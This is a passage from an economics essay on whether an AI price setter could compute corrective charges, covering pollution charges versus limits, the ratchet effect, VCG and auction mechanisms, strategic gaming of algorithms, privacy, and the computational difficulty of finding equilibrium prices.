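If Buchanan is right, no amount of computing power will reveal the correct charge. His argument explains why the survey and the language models can disagree so much without anyone being able to show which is right. Taken strictly, though, it also implies that we can't say an airport does more harm beside a school than in a desert. People make rough judgments like this all the time, and often agree on them. The objection is much stronger against a claim that a kilogram of nitrogen does exactly $30 of harm than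 against these rough judgments.

In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), William Baumol and Wallace Oates accepted that officials usually can't measure the harm well enough to calculate a Pigouvian tax. They proposed instead that a political process choose an acceptable level of pollution, and that the government use a charge to reach it as cheaply as possible.

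Suppose two farms must cut their run-off by 60 kilograms in total. At the first farm, each kilogram costs $2 more to prevent than the one before, so the 10th costs about $20 and the 40th about $80. At the second farm, costs rise twice as fast.

| | Cut by first farm | Cut by second farm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each farm must cut the same amount | 30 kg | 30 kg | $2,700 |
| Both farms pay $80 per kg of run-off | 40 kg | 20 kg | $2,400 |

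With the charge, each farm cuts its run-off until preventing another kilogram would cost more than $80, so the farm that can prevent run-off more cheaply cuts more. The government doesn't need to know either farm's costs. If it started with a charge of $60, the farms would cut only 45 kilograms, and the government would see that it had to raise the charge.

This is the version of Max that aims at a fixed limit. It makes an AI's job much more manageable, because the AI has to predict and measure run-off, which it can do well, but doesn't have to value a healthy river. But the limit may be far too strict or too loose. Baumol and Oates claimed only that this would be the cheapest way to reach the chosen level, not that the result would be the best possible.

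An AI could at least help people choose better limits by reporting how much it costs to prevent the last kilogram of pollution under each one. If that costs $80 on one river and $400 on a similar river nearby, the government could relax the stricter limit, tighten the looser one, and get the same total reduction for less money. Or voters might decide that they care five times as much about the second river. Either way, people would be comparing real alternatives instead of answering a survey about a hypothetical one.

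### What does a wrong price cost?

A price setter doesn't need a perfect value if small errors do little damage. The loss from an error grows with the square of the error, at least when people respond to a charge in proportion to its size and each unit of the activity does the same harm. If a toll is $2 too high instead of $1, it turns away twice as many drivers who should travel, and the average loss per forgone trip also doubles, so the total loss is four times as large.

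A charge at half the right level therefore achieves 75% of the possible gain. A charge at double the right level achieves no net gain, because the useful activity it prevents is worth as much as the harm it avoids, and any higher charge is worse than none. If the human figures for clean water were right and a price setter used values four times as high, the loss would be nine times that from having no charge, unless the activity stopped completely at a lower charge.

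The next table applies the same rule to EPA's carbon values. For each combination of charge and true harm, it shows how much of the possible gain the charge would achieve.

| Charge per tonne | True harm is $120 | True harm is $190 | True harm is $340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $120 | 100% | 86% | 58% |
| $190 | 66% | 100% | 81% |
| $340 | −236% | 38% | 100% |

A charge of $120 or $190 does fairly well in every column, so a price setter could do a lot of good without settling the argument over discounting. If the three values were equally likely forecasts, the best charge would be their average, about $217. But the values differ because of an ethical choice, and it isn't clear that we should average ethical views in the same way.

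The calculation assumes that the price setter has counted all the important effects. Suppose it charges a bus company for noise, which is easy to measure, but ignores how the service relieves elderly passengers' loneliness, which is hard to measure. If that benefit outweighs the harm from noise, the company should receive a subsidy, and even a perfectly accurate noise charge makes things worse.

#### When is a limit better than a charge?

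The price setter may also be wrong about what it costs to reduce a harm. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared a fixed charge with a fixed limit when the regulator has to choose before learning the true costs. His rule is:

advantage of a charge over a limit = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Here c is how quickly the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution rises as cuts increase, b is how quickly the benefit of one more unit cut falls, and σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. A positive result favours the charge, and a negative one favours the limit.

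Suppose the regulator's estimate of the cost of cutting another kilogram is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low, so σ² is 100. Each extra kilogram cut costs $2 more than the last, so c is 2. If costs turn out to be $10 higher than expected, farms should cut less than planned, by an amount that depends on b.

| | b = 1 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reduction in the planned cut | 3.3 kg | 1.7 kg |
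| Reduction under a fixed charge | 5 kg | 5 kg |
| Reduction under a fixed limit | 0 kg | 0 kg |
| Loss under the charge | $4.17 | $33.33 |
| Loss under the limit | $16.67 | $8.33 |
| Advantage of the charge | $12.50 | −$25.00 |

Farms adjust too much under the charge and not at all under the limit. When b is 1, each extra kilogram in the river does only a little more harm than the one before, so the charge is better because it lets farms adjust. When b is 4, the harm from each extra kilogram rises steeply, and a firm limit is safer. Carbon dioxide is close to the first case, because a tonne does nearly the same harm whether the world emits a little more or less that year. A river near the pollution level that kills its fish is more like the second.

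The rule has no term for errors about the value of the harm. Unless those errors are linked to errors about costs, they do the same damage under a charge as under a limit. The danger of misjudging the harm therefore remains under Baumol and Oates's approach, but the political process makes the judgment instead of the price setter.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002), pointed out that a regulator can announce a schedule of charges equal to the marginal harm at every level of pollution, instead of choosing between one fixed charge and one fixed limit. In the example with b equal to 4, the charge would rise by $4 for every kilogram by which farms fell short of the planned cut. If costs were $10 higher than expected, farms would cut 1.7 kilograms less than planned, which is exactly the right adjustment, and the regulator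 would not need to know their costs.

This suits an AI that can measure the total run-off and update the charge continuously. The price setter no longer needs to know the polluters' costs, but still has to know the marginal harm, and now at every level of pollution instead of just one.

### When people disagree about a risk

The cases so far assume that everyone agrees about an action's physical effects, or can soon find out. Harms from new technologies are harder to value because the company selling a product may honestly believe that it is much safer than other people think. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study this case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their example is an AI developer, but they argue that the results apply to any industry where harms are very uncertain and people have different expectations about them.

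Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from a new pesticide. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it will do $1 billion of damage, while the company thinks the chance is 1%. The regulator could charge for the damage in either of two ways:

- **After the damage occurs.** The company would have to pay the full $1 billion if things went wrong. It expects this to cost $10 million on average, so it sells the pesticide. By the regulator's estimate, the expected damage is $100 million, twice what the company would earn.
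- **Before the sale.** The regulator charges the $100 million that it expects the damage to be, and the company doesn't sell.

The charge before the sale stops the company's optimism from lowering its bill, but optimism is still a problem when the company can test the product on a small scale first, as it often can. Guerreiro and colleagues show that an optimistic company will want too large a test. It puts a high value on the results because it is nearly sure they will be good and let it sell to everyone.

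The regulator could correct this by setting a higher charge on testing for companies that are more optimistic. But it can't observe what a company believes, and every company would have a reason to seem more worried than it was, because that would lower its charge. A single charge for all companies would be too high for some and too low for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct rules work better. The regulator sets the size of the test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. Many governments already do something similar. The UK's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in 2015 in which firms could try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 other financial regulators have followed. Several countries have tested self-driving cars in the same way.

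The model uses society's beliefs about the risk to evaluate every outcome, and assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the regulator is wrong instead, its rules could keep a safe product off the market. Even so, the result implies a limit on what a price setter could do with charges alone. That limit hardly matters for traffic delays or run-off, where the effects are easy to observe. For a new chemical or AI system, the price setter would probably also need the power to require tests and block sales.

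AI might reduce the disagreement between the developer and society. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when the two share the same beliefs, charging for damage after it occurs leads to the right decisions about both testing and release. An AI forecaster with a good enough record could bring their beliefs closer together. But it would need the company's own safety data, and a company that expects the forecast to determine its charge has a reason to leave out the worst results.

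## Would people give the system true information?

Soviet factory managers had good reason to hide how much their factories could produce. Planners paid a bonus for beating the target, then used the results to set the next one. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes basing new targets on past results as almost universal in economic planning. Managers must weigh a larger bonus now against harder targets later, and the resulting loss of output is known as the ratchet effect.

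Suppose a plant makes 100 tonnes a year comfortably and could make 120. The manager gets $10 for each tonne above the target and loses $10 for each tonne below it. Each tonne above 100 costs the manager $4 in extra effort. If the target stayed at 100, the manager would make 120 tonnes and come out $120 ahead every year. But if each year's output becomes the next year's target, the manager collects the $200 bonus only once and puts in $80 of extra effort every year. After five years at 120 tonnes, the manager is $200 worse off than if the plant had stayed at 100.

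A faster computer would make this worse. If an AI planner revised the target every week, the manager would keep the bonus for only a week.

Economists have disagreed about how much the ratchet mattered in practice. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, modelled the standard Soviet bonus scheme and found that the ratchet usually but not always held output below capacity. David Granick argued in 1980 that the statistics showed no ratchet. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* uses East German data to challenge this, showing that planners did adjust targets afterwards, partly in response to performance.

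Soviet reformers tried to get more honest plans by tying managers' bonuses to both the target and the result. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1974) analyses this scheme. In a simple version, managers propose their own targets. They get $3 for each tonne they promise and $2 for each tonne above the promise, and lose $4 for each tonne they fall short. A manager who expects to make 120 tonnes gets $360 by promising 120, $340 by promising 100 and $350 by promising 130. The manager therefore earns the most that year by promising the amount they expect to make, but this may no longer be true if planners use the promise to set next year's terms.

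Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who learns from a firm's results and cannot commit in advance to ignoring them. A productive firm may then pretend to be an unproductive one. To get it to reveal that it is productive, the planner may have to offer better terms than would make sense in a one-time deal. Freixas and colleagues expect some form of this ratchet effect in any long relationship, including taxation, in which one side gradually learns what the other knows.

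An AI price setter would learn constantly, so it would have this problem whenever its charges depended on what it learned about the people paying them. A charge equal to the harm avoids the problem. The riverside farmer pays $90 because of what her nitrogen does to the river, regardless of what it would cost her to prevent the pollution. Limits are more vulnerable, because if the government tightens them wherever pollution turns out to be cheap to prevent, farmers have a reason to make prevention look expensive.

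Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments that found large ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market and almost none when there was. But if a single price setter served the whole economy, firms would have no alternative to it.

### Making honesty the best policy

Leonid Hurwicz gave economists a general way to study such problems. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007). Auctions and bonus schemes are both mechanisms. In 1972 he introduced the idea of an incentive-compatible mechanism, in which each person does best by reporting truthfully.

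The revelation principle, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard first formulated in 1973, makes it much easier to find the best mechanism. By this principle, if any mechanism can achieve a result, so can an incentive-compatible one that only asks people for their private information.

To see why, suppose that under a scheme for sharing out steel, every firm does best by asking for twice what it needs. The designer could add a program that asks each firm what it needs, doubles the answer and submits that to the scheme. Each firm gets the same amount of steel as before, and none gains by lying, because the program already exaggerates by the best amount.

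More computing power does not answer the incentive objection by itself. According to the revelation principle, if no truthful mechanism can achieve a result, no mechanism can, even one designed by a very powerful AI. An AI could still help by finding the best mechanism within that limit, or by learning facts that people would otherwise have to report.

The principle assumes that the designer will stick to the announced rule. The planner that Freixas and colleagues describe cannot promise this, so a firm that answers honestly this year may regret it next year.

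### A factory at night

One famous incentive-compatible mechanism computes social prices directly from people's reports. Economists call it the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. As in Ng and colleagues' version for AI agents, the outcome with the highest total reported value wins, and each person pays what their participation costs everyone else:

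payment = best total value for the others without this person − total value for the others at the chosen outcome

Suppose a firm wants to run its factory at night beside two neighbours. Running at night is worth 100 to the firm, and the neighbours report how much the noise would harm them.

| | Neighbours report 40 and 50 | Neighbours report 40 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 90 | 110 |
| Does the factory run? | Yes | No |
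| Firm pays | 90 | 0 |
| First neighbour pays | 0 | 30 |
| Second neighbour pays | 0 | 60 |

In the first case, the firm pays an amount exactly equal to the harm it does to the neighbours. The neighbours pay nothing, because the factory would still run if either neighbour's report were left out.

In the second case, the neighbours' reports stop the factory. Without the first neighbour, it would run, and the firm and the second neighbour would together gain 100 − 70 = 30, so the first neighbour's report costs them 30. Similarly, the second neighbour's report costs the firm and the first neighbour 100 − 40 = 60.

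Telling the truth is best for the firm because its report affects whether the factory runs but not how much the firm pays if it runs. If night operation were worth only 80 to the firm, it could get permission by claiming 100, but it would pay 90 and lose 10.

Reporting truthfully is best for the neighbours for the same reason. The second neighbour can stop the factory by reporting any harm above 60, and pays 60 whether the report is 70 or 700. Paying 60 is worth it if the noise would do 70 of harm, but not if it would do only 50.

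An AI is unlikely to find a better mechanism of this kind. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom present a theorem showing that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism of its type that makes honesty the best policy whatever others do, always chooses the most valuable outcome, and neither charges nor pays losing bidders.

### Why not pay the neighbours?

It may seem unfair that the neighbours get no compensation in the first case and have to pay for quiet in the second. The obvious remedy is to use the firm's money to compensate each neighbour for the harm they report.

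But then both neighbours would have a reason to exaggerate. The first, expecting the second to report 50, could claim 49 instead of 40 and still expect the factory to run. The second, expecting the first to report 40, could claim 59 instead of 50. The claims add up to 108, so the factory stays closed at night, even though running it would be worth 100 and cause only 90 of harm.

A mechanism can compensate the neighbours without giving them a reason to lie, but it requires outside money. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, analyse a version of Groves's mechanism in which, if the project goes ahead, each person receives the total net value that the others report for it. The first neighbour would receive 100 − 50 = 50 and the second 100 − 40 = 60, while the firm would still pay 90. Both neighbours would receive more than enough to cover their harm,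 and neither could raise their payment by exaggerating. But the neighbours' payments would total 110, so the treasury would have to add 20.

That gap equals the project's net gain (10) times one less than the number of people involved (2). With 1,001 people and the same net gain, it would be 10,000. The money is not necessarily wasted, since it goes to other people, but the treasury has to raise it.

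The version in the table has the opposite problem, because it collects 90 and pays out nothing. The treasury can spend the money elsewhere, but giving people shares that depend on their own reports would change their incentives.

A system that set every price by asking buyers and sellers for their values would also lose money. Ausubel and Milgrom quote Vickrey's 1961 warning that a state marketing agency using his method would pay suppliers more than it received from buyers. Suppose a seller's costs are $40 and a buyer values the good at $60. To give both a reason to be honest, the agency charges the buyer $40 and pays the seller $60, losing $20. The same conflict between honesty and a balanced budget limits voluntary bargaining.

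Green and Laffont suggest cutting the cost by asking only a random sample of people. Even if they count every subsidy as a pure loss, the best sample size grows no faster than roughly the cube root of the population. In one of their simulations, it was best to ask about 240 people out of a million. Sampling also gives people more reason to answer carefully. If a city asked all of its million residents, one person's report would almost never change the outcome, so people would have little to gain from working out their true value.

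#### Collusion and false names

The proof that honesty is best assumes that each person acts alone. Suppose the neighbours, whose true harms are 40 and 50, agree to report 150 each. The factory stays closed, and neither neighbour pays anything, because either report alone would have kept it closed. They avoid 90 of harm, and the firm loses 100.

One neighbour could do the same alone by registering as two households. Ausubel and Milgrom list collusion and false identities among the reasons the VCG mechanism is rarely used in practice. In their example of an auction for two radio licences, one bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair, and two others would each pay $0.5 billion for a single licence. If the two smaller bidders each bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing.

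### Asking polluters what it costs to clean up

Economists have also designed mechanisms for pollution, such as Evan Kwerel's 1977 scheme, in which firms report what it would cost them to cut their emissions. The regulator uses the reports to set the number of tradable licences and the price at which it promises to buy back unused ones. If firms exaggerate their costs, the buy-back price rises, which raises the market price of licences. If they understate their costs, the regulator issues fewer licences, which also raises the price. Licences are cheapest when everyone tells the truth, so firms that have to buy all their licences have a reason to report honestly.

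Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, point out that the scheme needs many competing firms and becomes cumbersome when a kilogram of pollution from one firm does more harm than a kilogram from another. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, adds that firms would exaggerate as much as possible if they got their licences free, because they could sell the extras back to the government. In an auction, by contrast, large bidders can often lower the price by asking for fewer licences than they want.

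Dasgupta and colleagues adapted the VCG mechanism instead. Each firm pays a tax equal to the total damage plus the other firms' clean-up costs, adjusted by an amount the firm can't influence. Any decision the firm makes changes the sum of its tax and its own costs by as much as it changes the cost to society, so the firm does best by being honest whatever the other firms do. The mechanism works even when pollutants differ, but the government's budget doesn't balance.

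#### Montero's auction, step by step

Montero's mechanism, published in its final form in 2008, achieves the same result with an auction that returns part of the money. Suppose two identical factories discharge waste into a river. Without regulation, each would discharge 60 kilograms a day. Being allowed to discharge one more kilogram is worth about $60 to a factory that discharges nothing, and $1 less for every kilogram it already discharges. The harm from one more kilogram rises by $1 for every kilogram already in the river, so the 40th does about $40 of harm. The auction would go like this:

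1. Each factory reports how many kilograms it wants to discharge at every possible price. An honest factory asks for 60 kilograms minus the price in dollars.
2. The regulator finds the price at which the total requested would make the harm from one more kilogram equal to the price. This is $40, at which each factory gets licences for 20 kilograms.
3. Each factory pays 20 × $40 = $800.
4. The regulator returns $100 to each factory, so that its final payment of $700 equals the cost it imposes on everyone else.

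The $700 has two parts. If one factory were absent, the other would discharge 30 kilograms, 10 more than it does now. The first factory's presence therefore raises total discharge from 30 to 40 kilograms, which does $350 of extra damage to the river. It also makes the other factory give up 10 kilograms of discharge worth $350 to it.

The next table shows what happens if one factory asks for less than it wants in order to lower the price.

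| | Honest request | Understated request |
|---|---|---|
| Licences received | 20 kg | 15 kg |
| Price per kilogram | $40 | $37.50 |
| Payment before the refund | $800 | $562.50 |
| Refund | $100 | $56.25 |
| Final payment | $700 | $506.25 |

If the factory understates its needs, it gives up 5 kilograms that are worth $212.50 to it. In an ordinary auction, this would save it $237.50, so it would profit from lying. With the refund, it would save only $193.75, so it does better by reporting its needs honestly.

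Refunds quickly become unimportant as the number of firms grows. In Montero's example, they are 10% of the payment with three firms, 2.6% with ten and less than 0.3% with 100. With many small polluters, such as farms along a river, no single one can affect the price much. A simple Pigouvian charge then works almost as well, and the price setter hardly needs to ask about their costs.

The auction also handles collusion better than the VCG mechanism. If the two factories collude, their best plan is to make one honest bid for both. They still discharge 40 kilograms, but they pay $800 between them instead of $1,400.

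These mechanisms solve only part of the price setter's problem. Montero assumes that the regulator can measure every firm's pollution and knows how much damage it does, and so do Dasgupta and colleagues. The mechanisms get polluters to reveal their costs, but a system that corrects market prices most needs to know how much the people downstream mind the pollution. Asking them raises the same difficulties as asking the factory's neighbours.

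### What changes if the AI can observe more?

A price setter needs people's reports only for facts it can't find out for itself. In 1980, Dasgupta and colleagues assumed that monitoring costs nothing, and cheap sensors bring that assumption much closer to the truth. An AI might also estimate a factory's clean-up costs from its equipment and energy use, which would leave the factory with less information it could misreport.

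Parson would let Max compel firms to hand over such data, and thinks sensor readings and internal accounts are hard to falsify. That seems optimistic when large charges depend on the data. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests.

The problem is worse if the AI predicts harm from records that people can alter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sellers that set each customer's price using data about that customer. Some buyers put effort into changing their data to seem less willing to pay, so standard algorithms set prices too low. More data does not reduce the error, because buyers are responding to the pricing rule itself.

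Suppose a price setter predicts run-off from farm records and charges $10 for each point on a risk score. Falsifying the records costs a farm $1 for the first point it removes, $3 for the second, $5 for the third and so on. Each farm removes five points, because removing the fifth costs $9 and saves $10, while removing the sixth would cost $11. Every charge is then $50 too low, and collecting the same records from a million more farms would not reveal the mistake.

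The survey describes how a seller can first charge random prices that don't depend on buyers' data, so buyers have no reason to change it. The seller then uses what it learns to estimate and correct for the manipulation. If the seller knows how costly manipulation is, its total losses from learning grow only with the square root of the number of sales. With a hundred times as many sales, the total loss is ten times as large, and the loss per sale is a tenth as large.

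In the farm example, the price setter would learn to add five points to every score. But each farm would still spend $25 falsifying its records, because any farm that stopped would pay $50 more. A farm that had always kept honest records would also pay $50 too much.

The right correction may soon change, because today's algorithmic decisions affect how much it will cost to game the system tomorrow (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026, *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*). High charges could, for example, create a market for software that falsifies farm records cheaply. Alhanouti and colleagues find that algorithms limit gaming better over time when they take this into account. People also don't manipulate systems as a perfectly rational person would, according to evidence cited in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), so a correction that assumes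 they do could be too large or too small.

#### Gaming or improvement?

Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to game. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that people are more likely to adapt their behaviour as algorithms become more transparent. Institutions then retrain their algorithms, and people adapt again. A bank may be able to hide some details of its credit model, but a price setter has to tell people what would lower their charges so that they can respond by doing less harm.

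The price setter therefore has to make real improvements more attractive than faking them. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that designers who plan for strategic behaviour can get more people to choose improvement over manipulation. This is another reason to base the riverside farmer's charge on run-off measured in the stream, because altering her records would then not change what she pays.

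#### When AI agents make the reports

Many people would probably let their AI agents report to the price setter. An agent could quickly search for profitable lies, so a mechanism that works now because few people look for loopholes might fail. Under the VCG mechanism, an agent acting alone would find no profitable lies. But agents for the factory's neighbours might discover that they could both report 150, and an agent could register false households far faster than a person.

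Some evidence suggests that collusion by algorithms can break down. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that colluded very effectively with copies of itself. Many did so, especially when they could override it. But the algorithm's users earned less than they might have hoped, which discouraged others from adopting it, and market prices were lower.

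That result may not apply to the neighbours. A seller in a price-fixing agreement can often gain by undercutting the others, but a neighbour gains nothing by breaking the agreement to report 150. If the other neighbour keeps to it, the factory stays closed and the neighbour who reports honestly still pays nothing. A price setter using the VCG mechanism would therefore need reliable proof of identity and some way to detect coordinated reports.

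### Rigging the agreed price

A buyer and seller could also rig the price that Pigovian Max starts from. How much they could gain depends on how Max calculates its adjustment.

With a charge based only on physical harm, they would gain nothing. The riverside farmer owes $90 a tonne whether she and the dealer record a price of $600 or $1. Rigging becomes profitable when the adjustment depends on the price or on who is buying:

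- **Rents.** The monopolist that charges $7 for a $4 product could record a price of $4 and collect the other $3 as a membership fee through a related company, which would leave Max no profit to take.
- **Help for poorer buyers.** A rich person could pay a poor person to buy something at the lower price and hand it over.

Subsidies also reward people for inventing transactions. If Max pays $30 for every flu jab, a clinic and a patient could report a jab that never happened and split the money. Charges encourage people to hide real transactions. Systems that already compute prices from bids, such as electricity markets, also have to guard against manipulation.

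Parson suggests Max could check some agreed prices against its own estimates, calculated the way Price Max would. Tax authorities already do something similar for trades between branches of the same multinational company. But each check requires data about costs and demand that Pigovian Max was supposed to get from the market.

### What would monitoring cost in privacy?

A price setter can get private information by giving people a reason to reveal it, which can cost the treasury money, or by watching them, which reduces their privacy.

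How much privacy people lose depends on what the system monitors. A sensor where a factory's waste pipe meets the river reveals little about anyone's life. Checking a neighbour's claim that noise does 50 of harm is much more intrusive, because the system might need to know how the neighbour sleeps, whether they are ill and what hours they work. So monitoring is most intrusive when it checks how much people mind a physical effect, which is also what the price setter finds hardest to estimate.

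Parson argues that the privacy question could go either way. People might object more strongly to a quasi-state system collecting their data than to a private company doing so. But Max might be more likely than Facebook, Google or Amazon to require consent and ban the reuse of data. Such limits could also do more damage to Max than to private firms, which learn about their customers by dealing with them directly. And if people were outraged enough, Max might lose access to the data altogether.

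The VCG mechanism is less intrusive than monitoring, since the neighbours report only a number and don't have to prove it. But it works only if the price setter doesn't use that number against them later. If Max used a neighbour's report of 70 to set a tailored tax, the neighbour would have a reason to report a lower number.

A ban on reusing reports would therefore encourage honesty as well as protect privacy, but people would have to believe the ban would last, which depends partly on the motives of whoever runs the system. A neighbour who expects this year's report to raise next year's taxes is in much the same position as the Soviet manager who could make 120 tonnes but stops at 100.

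## Do the right prices exist, and can they be computed?

Even if everyone reports truthfully and the price setter has all the facts it needs, it still has to compute prices from them. Hayek and Lange disagreed about whether anyone could solve the equations in time, and who was closer to the truth depends on the form of the equations.

### The easy case

Suppose a workshop has 100 machine-hours a week and can make two goods. Good A earns $6 a unit and takes 2 hours. Good B earns $5 and takes 1 hour, but customers will buy at most 60 units. The best plan is to make 60 units of B, which earns $300, and use the other 40 hours to make 20 units of A, which earns $120, for a total of $420.

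With one more hour, the workshop could make another half-unit of A, so the shadow price of an hour is $3. The limit on sales of B has a shadow price of $2, because one more customer for B would bring in $5 but take an hour worth $3 away from A.

With these two prices, anyone can check that no other plan is better without going through the alternatives. At $3 an hour and $2 for each possible sale of B, the workshop's resources are worth 100 × $3 + 60 × $2 = $420. Each unit of A earns $6 and uses $6 of hours. Each unit of B earns $5 and uses $3 of hours and one possible sale, worth $2. Neither product earns more than the resources it uses, so no plan can earn more than $420.

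The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out this approach, now called linear programming, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. He published it in 1939 and saw that the same calculation could produce prices for a planned economy. He shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics.

Even here, an hour is worth $3 only while the workshop has at least 60 hours. With fewer, it would make only B, and another hour would be worth $5. The manager also can't tell from the price how much of A to make, because at $3 an hour A breaks even at any output. At $2.99 the manager would want to use every available hour on A, and at $3.01 none. A planner would have to announce the quantity as well, unless each extra unit costs more to make than the last, as in Lange's bicycle factories.

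Computers can solve very large problems of this kind. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) found it trivial to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. His system starts from a table of how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other good. It then finds outputs that cover both what citizens want and what producers use up, and would recalculate them every night. He assumes that everyone involved wants to cooperate.

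Specialised software can handle much larger problems. In 2025 Google researchers tested a solver called PDLP on eleven linear problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero entries. An entry might record how much steel a bicycle needs. On a single machine, the solver came within 1% of the best result on eight of the problems, in less than six days each.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, whether this would be enough for a whole economy. The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct goods, and commercial software could already solve a linear problem with that many unknowns in minutes. But a full plan must treat bread in one city today and bread in another city next month as different goods, so it has many more unknowns. By a standard worst-case formula, solving time grows with the problem's size to the power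 of 3.5. With a thousand times as many goods, a problem that took one minute would take about 30 billion times as long, or 60,000 years.

That formula overestimates the difficulty for real economies, because most goods use only a few others as inputs and solvers can skip the zeros in the input table. If each of the 12 million goods used 20 inputs, the table would have 240 million nonzero entries, which is near the small end of the range in Google's test. Shalizi's other objection, that many industries have increasing returns, has held up better. In a linear problem, doubling output takes twice the inputs. With increasing returns it takes less than twice, and the problem can be far harder to solve.

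A fast solution is also only as accurate as the figures in the table. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, point out that the same raw materials go into many different products, so a planner has to optimise all the supply chains together. These links also spread errors from one plan to another. If good A takes 2.5 hours instead of the 2 in the table, the workshop will deliver 16 units instead of 20, and every plan that relied on the other four will fail.

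### Prices that never settle

Lange's board would set prices without a table, by raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses until they settled. In *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, Scarf (1960) constructed an economy in which prices adjusted this way never settle.

In his simplest example, a baker owns 60 units of bread, a cheesemaker 60 of cheese and a winemaker 60 of wine. The baker wants bread and cheese in equal amounts, and neither is any use to him without the other. The cheesemaker wants cheese and wine in the same way, and the winemaker wants wine and bread. If all three prices are equal, each person keeps half of what they own and trades the other half, and every market clears.

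Suppose the board starts with bread at $2 and the other goods at $1. The baker's stock is then worth $120. A unit of bread plus a unit of cheese costs $3, so he can afford 40 of each, including the bread he keeps.

| | Price | Baker wants | Cheesemaker wants | Winemaker wants | Total wanted | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | $2 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Cheese | $1 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
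| Wine | $1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

Bread is too expensive compared with the other two goods, but only the bread market is in balance. The board therefore leaves the price of bread alone at first, raises the price of cheese and lowers the price of wine. The price of bread soon falls, but by then the price of cheese is rising toward $2. The price of wine rises next, and then all three prices return to where they began.

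Scarf proved that this goes on forever by finding two quantities that the adjustment never changes. In this example, the three prices always multiply to 2 and their squares always add up to 6. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would multiply to about 2.83, so the board can never reach them. The proof assumes that the board adjusts prices continuously. If it moves in steps, each step takes the prices slightly further from the right ones.

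The example is extreme, but Scarf found others with more ordinary preferences and thought instability was probably fairly common. Prices do settle if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that when one good becomes more expensive, people want more of every other good. In Scarf's example, more expensive cheese makes the baker want less bread.

Markets without a board can have the same trouble. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports on laboratory markets where people traded in versions of Scarf's economy. Prices moved towards the right level in the versions where theory predicted they would settle, and circled in the predicted direction in those where it predicted circling.

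A price setter could use a better rule. *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (Kumar and Shubik, 2004) shows that the same set of prices can be stable under one adjustment rule and unstable under another. Scarf later developed an algorithm guaranteed to compute market-clearing prices. According to *Scarf Instability and Production* (Fukiharu and Imamura, 2009), this algorithm led to the models that economists now use to evaluate policies.

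But better methods need more information. Scarf's algorithm requires information about what people would buy at prices they have never faced, while Lange's board only had to count stocks. Donald Saari and Carl Simon showed in 1978 that a price-adjustment rule that reliably reaches equilibrium prices has to use nearly all the information about how demand for each good responds to the price of every other. With a million goods, there are a trillion such responses. Most are close to zero, and an AI could estimate many of the others from small price experiments, so this is more of an obstacle for Lange's board than for an AI with good data.

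### Prices that exist but are hard to find

In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that market-clearing prices exist in a very general model of an economy. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a solution without showing how to find it. Scarf's algorithm always reaches an answer, but it may take an extremely long time. *Elusive equilibria*, an article for general readers in Plus, explains that nobody knows a fast way to find the points that one famous fixed-point theorem guarantees.

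Something can be certain to exist and still be hard to find. Imagine a maze of one-way corridors where every room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room with a way out but no way in. You can never return to a room you have visited, because that room would need a second way in, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But a short set of rules can describe a maze with 2¹⁰⁰ rooms. At a billion rooms a second, walking through all of them would take about 40 trillion years.

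PPAD is the class of problems that amount to finding a dead end in such a maze. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). Most experts believe no fast algorithm exists for PPAD-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

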